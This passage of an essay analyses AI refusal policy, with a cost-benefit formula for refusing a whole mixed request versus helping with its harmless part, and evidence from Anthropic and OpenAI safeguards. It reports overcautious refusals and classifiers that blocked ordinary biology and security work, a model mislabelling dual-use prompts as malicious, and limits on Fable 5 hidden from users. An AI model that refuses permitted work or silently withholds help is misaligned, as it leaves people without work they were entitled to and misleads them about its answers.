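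Zheng and colleagues also found that nine language models from 2025 or earlier gave vague answers less often than other kinds of refusal. Several of the reward models they tested, which score replies during training, ranked vague answers last. Training with such scores would push models towards the refusals that users disliked most. OpenAI's safe-completion reward, published two months later, pushes models away from those refusals.

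### What biologists and security researchers lose

People whose ordinary work resembles an attack probably lose the most from whole refusal. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with classifiers that blocked almost all biology queries. Blocked requests went to Claude Opus 5, which was less capable in biology, so users still got answers, but weaker ones.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests, while the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research questions. If so, most of the earlier fallbacks were for requests that Anthropic now considers acceptable, including questions about symptoms and lab results. Some of the remaining fallbacks are also false alarms, because Anthropic deliberately keeps a safety margin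 that blocks some very likely harmless requests.

The 85% figure is a relative reduction, so it doesn't measure the share of biology questions the classifier still blocks. The classifier still blocked most questions from professionals. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design went to the weaker model, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

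For security work, the best evidence comes from comparing Fable with Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. He attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that interrupted tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a gap of only 0.7 points between the 5.2 versions (74.6% against 75.3%) on a related set of scientific tasks. The tests contain different tasks, so the smaller gap doesn't show that the safeguards improved.

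A security researcher could lose more. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on a test of simulated cyber operations and 89.6% on rediscovering known software flaws. Anthropic gives no scores for Fable 5.2 on either test. Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 67.6% and 81.3%, between eight and nine points below Mythos. But most security questions that trigger Fable's safeguards go to the older Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, so the loss is probably larger than that.

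These tests measure what happens when a safeguard treats harmless work as dangerous. A whole refusal does the same to the harmless part of a mixed request, though none of the tests used mixed requests.

### When whole refusal is worth it

Suppose a developer has to choose one policy for everyone who sends the same mixed request. The model will withhold the harmful part under either policy, so the developer is only deciding whether it should answer the harmless part. If a share $p$ of the $N$ senders is malicious and the harmless part has value $B$ to each honest sender, honest senders lose a total of $N(1-p)B$ under whole refusal.

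Let $H$ be the harm from one completed attack, and let $s$ be the extra chance that whole refusal prevents it:

$$s = P(\text{harm after partial compliance}) - P(\text{harm after whole refusal})$$

Whole refusal then prevents an expected harm of $NpsH$. Dividing both totals by $N$, we find that it is the better policy when

$$p \times s \times H > (1-p) \times B$$

or equivalently when $H/B > (1-p)/(ps)$.

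If $s$ is 0.05, an invented value, whole refusal stops one in twenty of the attacks that partial compliance would have allowed. If 1 sender in 10,000 is malicious, $H$ must then exceed about 200,000 times $B$ for whole refusal to be worthwhile. If the user has stated a harmful aim, and 90% of people who write such a message mean it, $H$ needs to exceed only 2.2 times $B$.

If the mail tool saves an honest user time worth $20, whole refusal makes sense in the first case only if a single fraud would cost at least about $4 million. In the second case, a $44 fraud would be enough. The same request can therefore justify opposite policies depending on what else the user wrote.

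This table shows how many times larger than $B$ the harm must be for other values of $p$ and $s$:

| Malicious senders | $s = 0.5$ | $s = 0.05$ | $s = 0.005$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 198 | 1,980 | 19,800 |
| 1 in 2 | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 22 |

### Which of the numbers we know

The value of $s$ is the weakest of the four. No experiment has measured it, and many of the attackers in companies' reports carried on after a refusal. $s$ can't exceed the chance that the attack would have succeeded after a partial reply. If only 2% of would-be fraudsters with a working mail tool ever complete a fraud, $s$ is at most 0.02, even if refusal stops every one of them. It could be negative, for example if a refusal drives an attacker from a monitored model to an unmonitored one.

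Providers can estimate $p$ from the accounts they ban, but this misses the attackers who hide best. The wording of a request can also change $p$ a lot. A phrase raises $p$ from 1 in 10,000 to 90% only if it is about 90,000 times as common among malicious senders as among honest ones. "Help me defraud these customers" might meet that standard, although novelists and people testing the model also write such things. A phrase that is only ten times as common among attackers raises $p$ to about 1 in 1,000, and the harm must still be about 20,000 times $B$.

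We know a little more about $B$. User ratings show that refusals are unpopular, but we can't convert a four-point drop into dollars and compare it with the loss from a fraud. $B$ is smaller than the full value of the mail tool, because an honest user can ask again for the tool alone. If the tool is worth $20 and a quarter of honest users give up after a refusal, the average loss per honest user is $5, plus the time the others spend on a second message.

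Attackers can ask again too, which lowers $s$. Whole refusal therefore works best when attackers give up more easily than honest users do. That seems unlikely for fraud, since a fraudster has money to gain, while someone organizing a staff exercise can do something else instead. It is more plausible when the attacker is acting on impulse.

Past frauds give a rough idea of $H$ for the bank request. There is no comparable record for an engineered pandemic, and estimates of the harm could reasonably differ by a factor of a thousand.

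The formula counts each request separately, so it leaves out the possibility that someone who gets several refusals will stop using the model altogether. It also gives no weight to the idea that helping a person who has stated a harmful aim is wrong even if the help makes no difference.

### How the developers' rules compare

OpenAI's default fits a low value of $p$. Under the October 2025 *Model Spec*, OpenAI (2025) expects models to follow instructions, except for specific categories of instructions that require a refusal or a safe completion, and to assume good intentions when intent is unclear. The changes that OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list for the spec's August 18, 2026 update cover relationships with teenage users, false premises and candor about a model's abilities, but not partial help.

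OpenAI doesn't want a model to do this kind of calculation for itself. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that if OpenAI trained models to obey instructions according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. So the formula could help the people who write OpenAI's categories, but the model is supposed to apply those categories regardless of its own assessment of the balance in a particular message.

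The policy on illicit behavior that Yuan and colleagues describe contains something close to $s$. It restricts step-by-step guidance and can also restrict troubleshooting, revealing sensitive data and suggesting ideas. Ordinary mail-server settings make fraud only slightly easier, so a model following only this policy could supply them.

The policy makes an exception for users who clearly intend harm, refusing them even permitted information, and this also fits the formula. Stating a harmful aim raises $p$ so much that even a small chance of preventing harm outweighs the loss to the few senders who were joking or writing fiction.

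This reasoning depends on reading intent correctly, which is difficult. Yuan and colleagues report that their own intent classifier tended to label dual-use prompts malicious, and their example of a prompt with ambiguous intent is "exploit this buffer overflow". Security students do exercises like that. If a model treats such a request as 90% likely to be malicious when the true figure is 10%, it will refuse once the harm reaches 2.2 times $B$, when the correct threshold is 180 times $B$.

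The formula also can't justify all of the strictness towards people who state a harmful aim. In the spherical-bomb example, withholding the volume formula prevents almost nothing because it is in geometry textbooks. That puts $s$ near zero, so whole refusal fails the test however high $p$ is. OpenAI's concern about implicit endorsement is an objection to taking part rather than a prediction about harm, so the formula doesn't account for it.

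Anthropic's constitution comes closer to having the model do the calculation. In it, Askell and Carlsmith recommend choosing one policy for everyone who might send a given message, which amounts to comparing the two sides of the inequality. They say some requests are too dangerous to help with even if only one sender in a million is malicious. With $s$ at 0.05, that corresponds to a harm more than 20 million times $B$. For less severe harms, the same exercise usually favors helping with the harmless part.

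The constitution also requires Claude to be open about declining, but some of Anthropic's own safeguards were not open at first. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 had limits on helping to develop advanced language models that Anthropic had not made visible to users. Anthropic estimated that the limits affected about 0.03% of traffic. It later made them visible, apologized for making the wrong tradeoff, and warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. In one respect, a hidden limit is worse for honest users than an open refusal, because users who don't know an answer is incomplete have no reason to look elsewhere.

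### Why the gravest harms get stricter rules

When $H$ is large enough, whole refusal can be worthwhile even if nearly every sender is honest. Suppose a pathogen released deliberately would do $1 trillion of damage, the harmless part of a request is worth $1,000 to an honest biologist, and whole refusal prevents one attack in a thousand. Whole refusal then breaks even when one sender in a million is malicious. For a fraud costing $10,000, with the same $B$ and $s$, it would break even only if about 99% of senders were malicious.

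Anthropic's two reasons for being strict about biology correspond to $H$ and $s$. The harm could be catastrophic, and the company's tests suggest that Fable 5 could give an attacker capabilities available nowhere else. Attackers can't easily get around a refusal if no other source has the answer. Mail-server settings are at the opposite extreme, because the potential harm is small and the information is widely available.

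The company adds that the same work in biology is often both dangerous and beneficial. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from components of snake venom. This overlap makes it harder to separate a request into harmless and harmful parts. It also makes $B$ larger, because refusing may delay a medicine rather than waste an afternoon of a biologist's time.

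For a school-level question about vaccines, $s$ should be close to zero, because the answer brings nobody nearer to a weapon. A developer that uses a fixed guess for $s$ instead will refuse far too much, since a large enough $H$ could then justify refusing almost any question about biology. And if withholding only the dangerous part of an answer would prevent the harm, that harm doesn't justify refusing the harmless part too.

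Anthropic argues that waiting for a more precise classifier than the broad one it launched with would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology. On that view, the burden on biologists was justified because programmers and analysts could use the model sooner. This is a reasonable defense of a temporary block, but it weakens once the company has had time to improve the classifier.

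Rerouting also reduces what honest users lose when the classifier is strict. If a less capable model answers in place of Fable, they lose only the difference between the two answers, so $B$ is smaller. The classifier reroutes the whole request, so the harmless parts of a mixed message presumably go to the weaker model as well. Rerouting is a third option besides whole refusal and partial compliance, and it may suit subjects where the danger comes from the strongest model's extra ability.

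### Giving vetted users more access

A developer can also set different policies for different users. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026), Fable 5.2, with its safeguards, is available to all users, while organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programs. The standard price is the same for both, so the only added burden on an approved organization is the application.

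Anthropic has described vetting such users by hand for earlier models, checking whether the organization is legitimate, whether it follows Anthropic's policies and how well it protects its information. OpenAI runs a similar program for selected institutions that have service agreements with it. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

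Vetting helps by splitting senders into two groups with different values of $p$. Suppose a million people send a request and 100 of them are malicious. If half of the honest senders pass vetting and none of the malicious ones do, developers don't need whole refusal for the vetted group. Among the rest, $p$ doubles to about 1 in 5,000. With $s$ at 0.05, the harm that would justify refusing them falls from 200,000$B$ to 100,000$B$. $B$ probably falls as well, because many of the people who would lose the most from a refusal have moved to the vetted group.

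Real vetting won't be that accurate. An employee of an approved laboratory may have bad intentions, and an outsider may steal an account. Vetted accounts are valuable targets because their safeguards are weaker or absent. Anthropic pays outside companies to watch public forums and black markets for leaked credentials.

Vetting also favors people who work for established institutions. A student, an independent security researcher or a doctor in a small clinic may have a good reason to ask but no organization to apply through. They remain under the stricter rules, and their losses are easy to overlook once the large laboratories stop complaining. For the bank request, vetting would be out of proportion, because nobody should need an institutional affiliation to set up a newsletter.

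### The case for a simple strict rule

Everything so far assumes that a model can tell which parts of a request are harmless and help with those alone. The best argument for refusing the whole request is that separating the parts is difficult. A model that refuses whenever any part is unacceptable never has to decide whether the mail tool is a separate task or the first half of a fraud. It also can't make the mistake Anthropic's testers saw in Fable 5.1, which, when asked about drugs, revealed too much while explaining what it would do instead.

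Such a rule is also more predictable for users. A developer can state it in a sentence and test it by checking whether the model declined, and reviewers don't have to argue about whether half an answer counts as a failure. For a small company without policy experts to write detailed categories, this may matter more than a few points of user satisfaction.

The formula can account for mistakes in separating the parts. If these give an attacker enough extra material to complete the harm in another 2% of cases, $s$ rises from 0.05 to 0.07. With 1 malicious sender in 10,000, whole refusal is then justified when the harm is at least about 143,000 times $B$, down from 200,000 times. Most frauds do far less harm than that, but the same 2% would be a strong argument for whole refusal where a mistake could contribute to a biological weapon.

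But the rule is less predictable than it looks, because the model must still decide whether any part of the request is harmful, and o3's inconsistent answers to the fireworks question show how unreliable that decision can be. A wrong decision also has worse consequences under a strict rule. If the model mistakes a training exercise for fraud, the organizer goes without the email under partial compliance, but without both the email and the mail tool under whole refusal.

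A developer can make a model more predictable by blocking an entire subject, because the model then only has to recognize the topic. Anthropic came close to this with biology when it launched Fable 5, but this sent even people who asked what their lab results meant to the weaker model.
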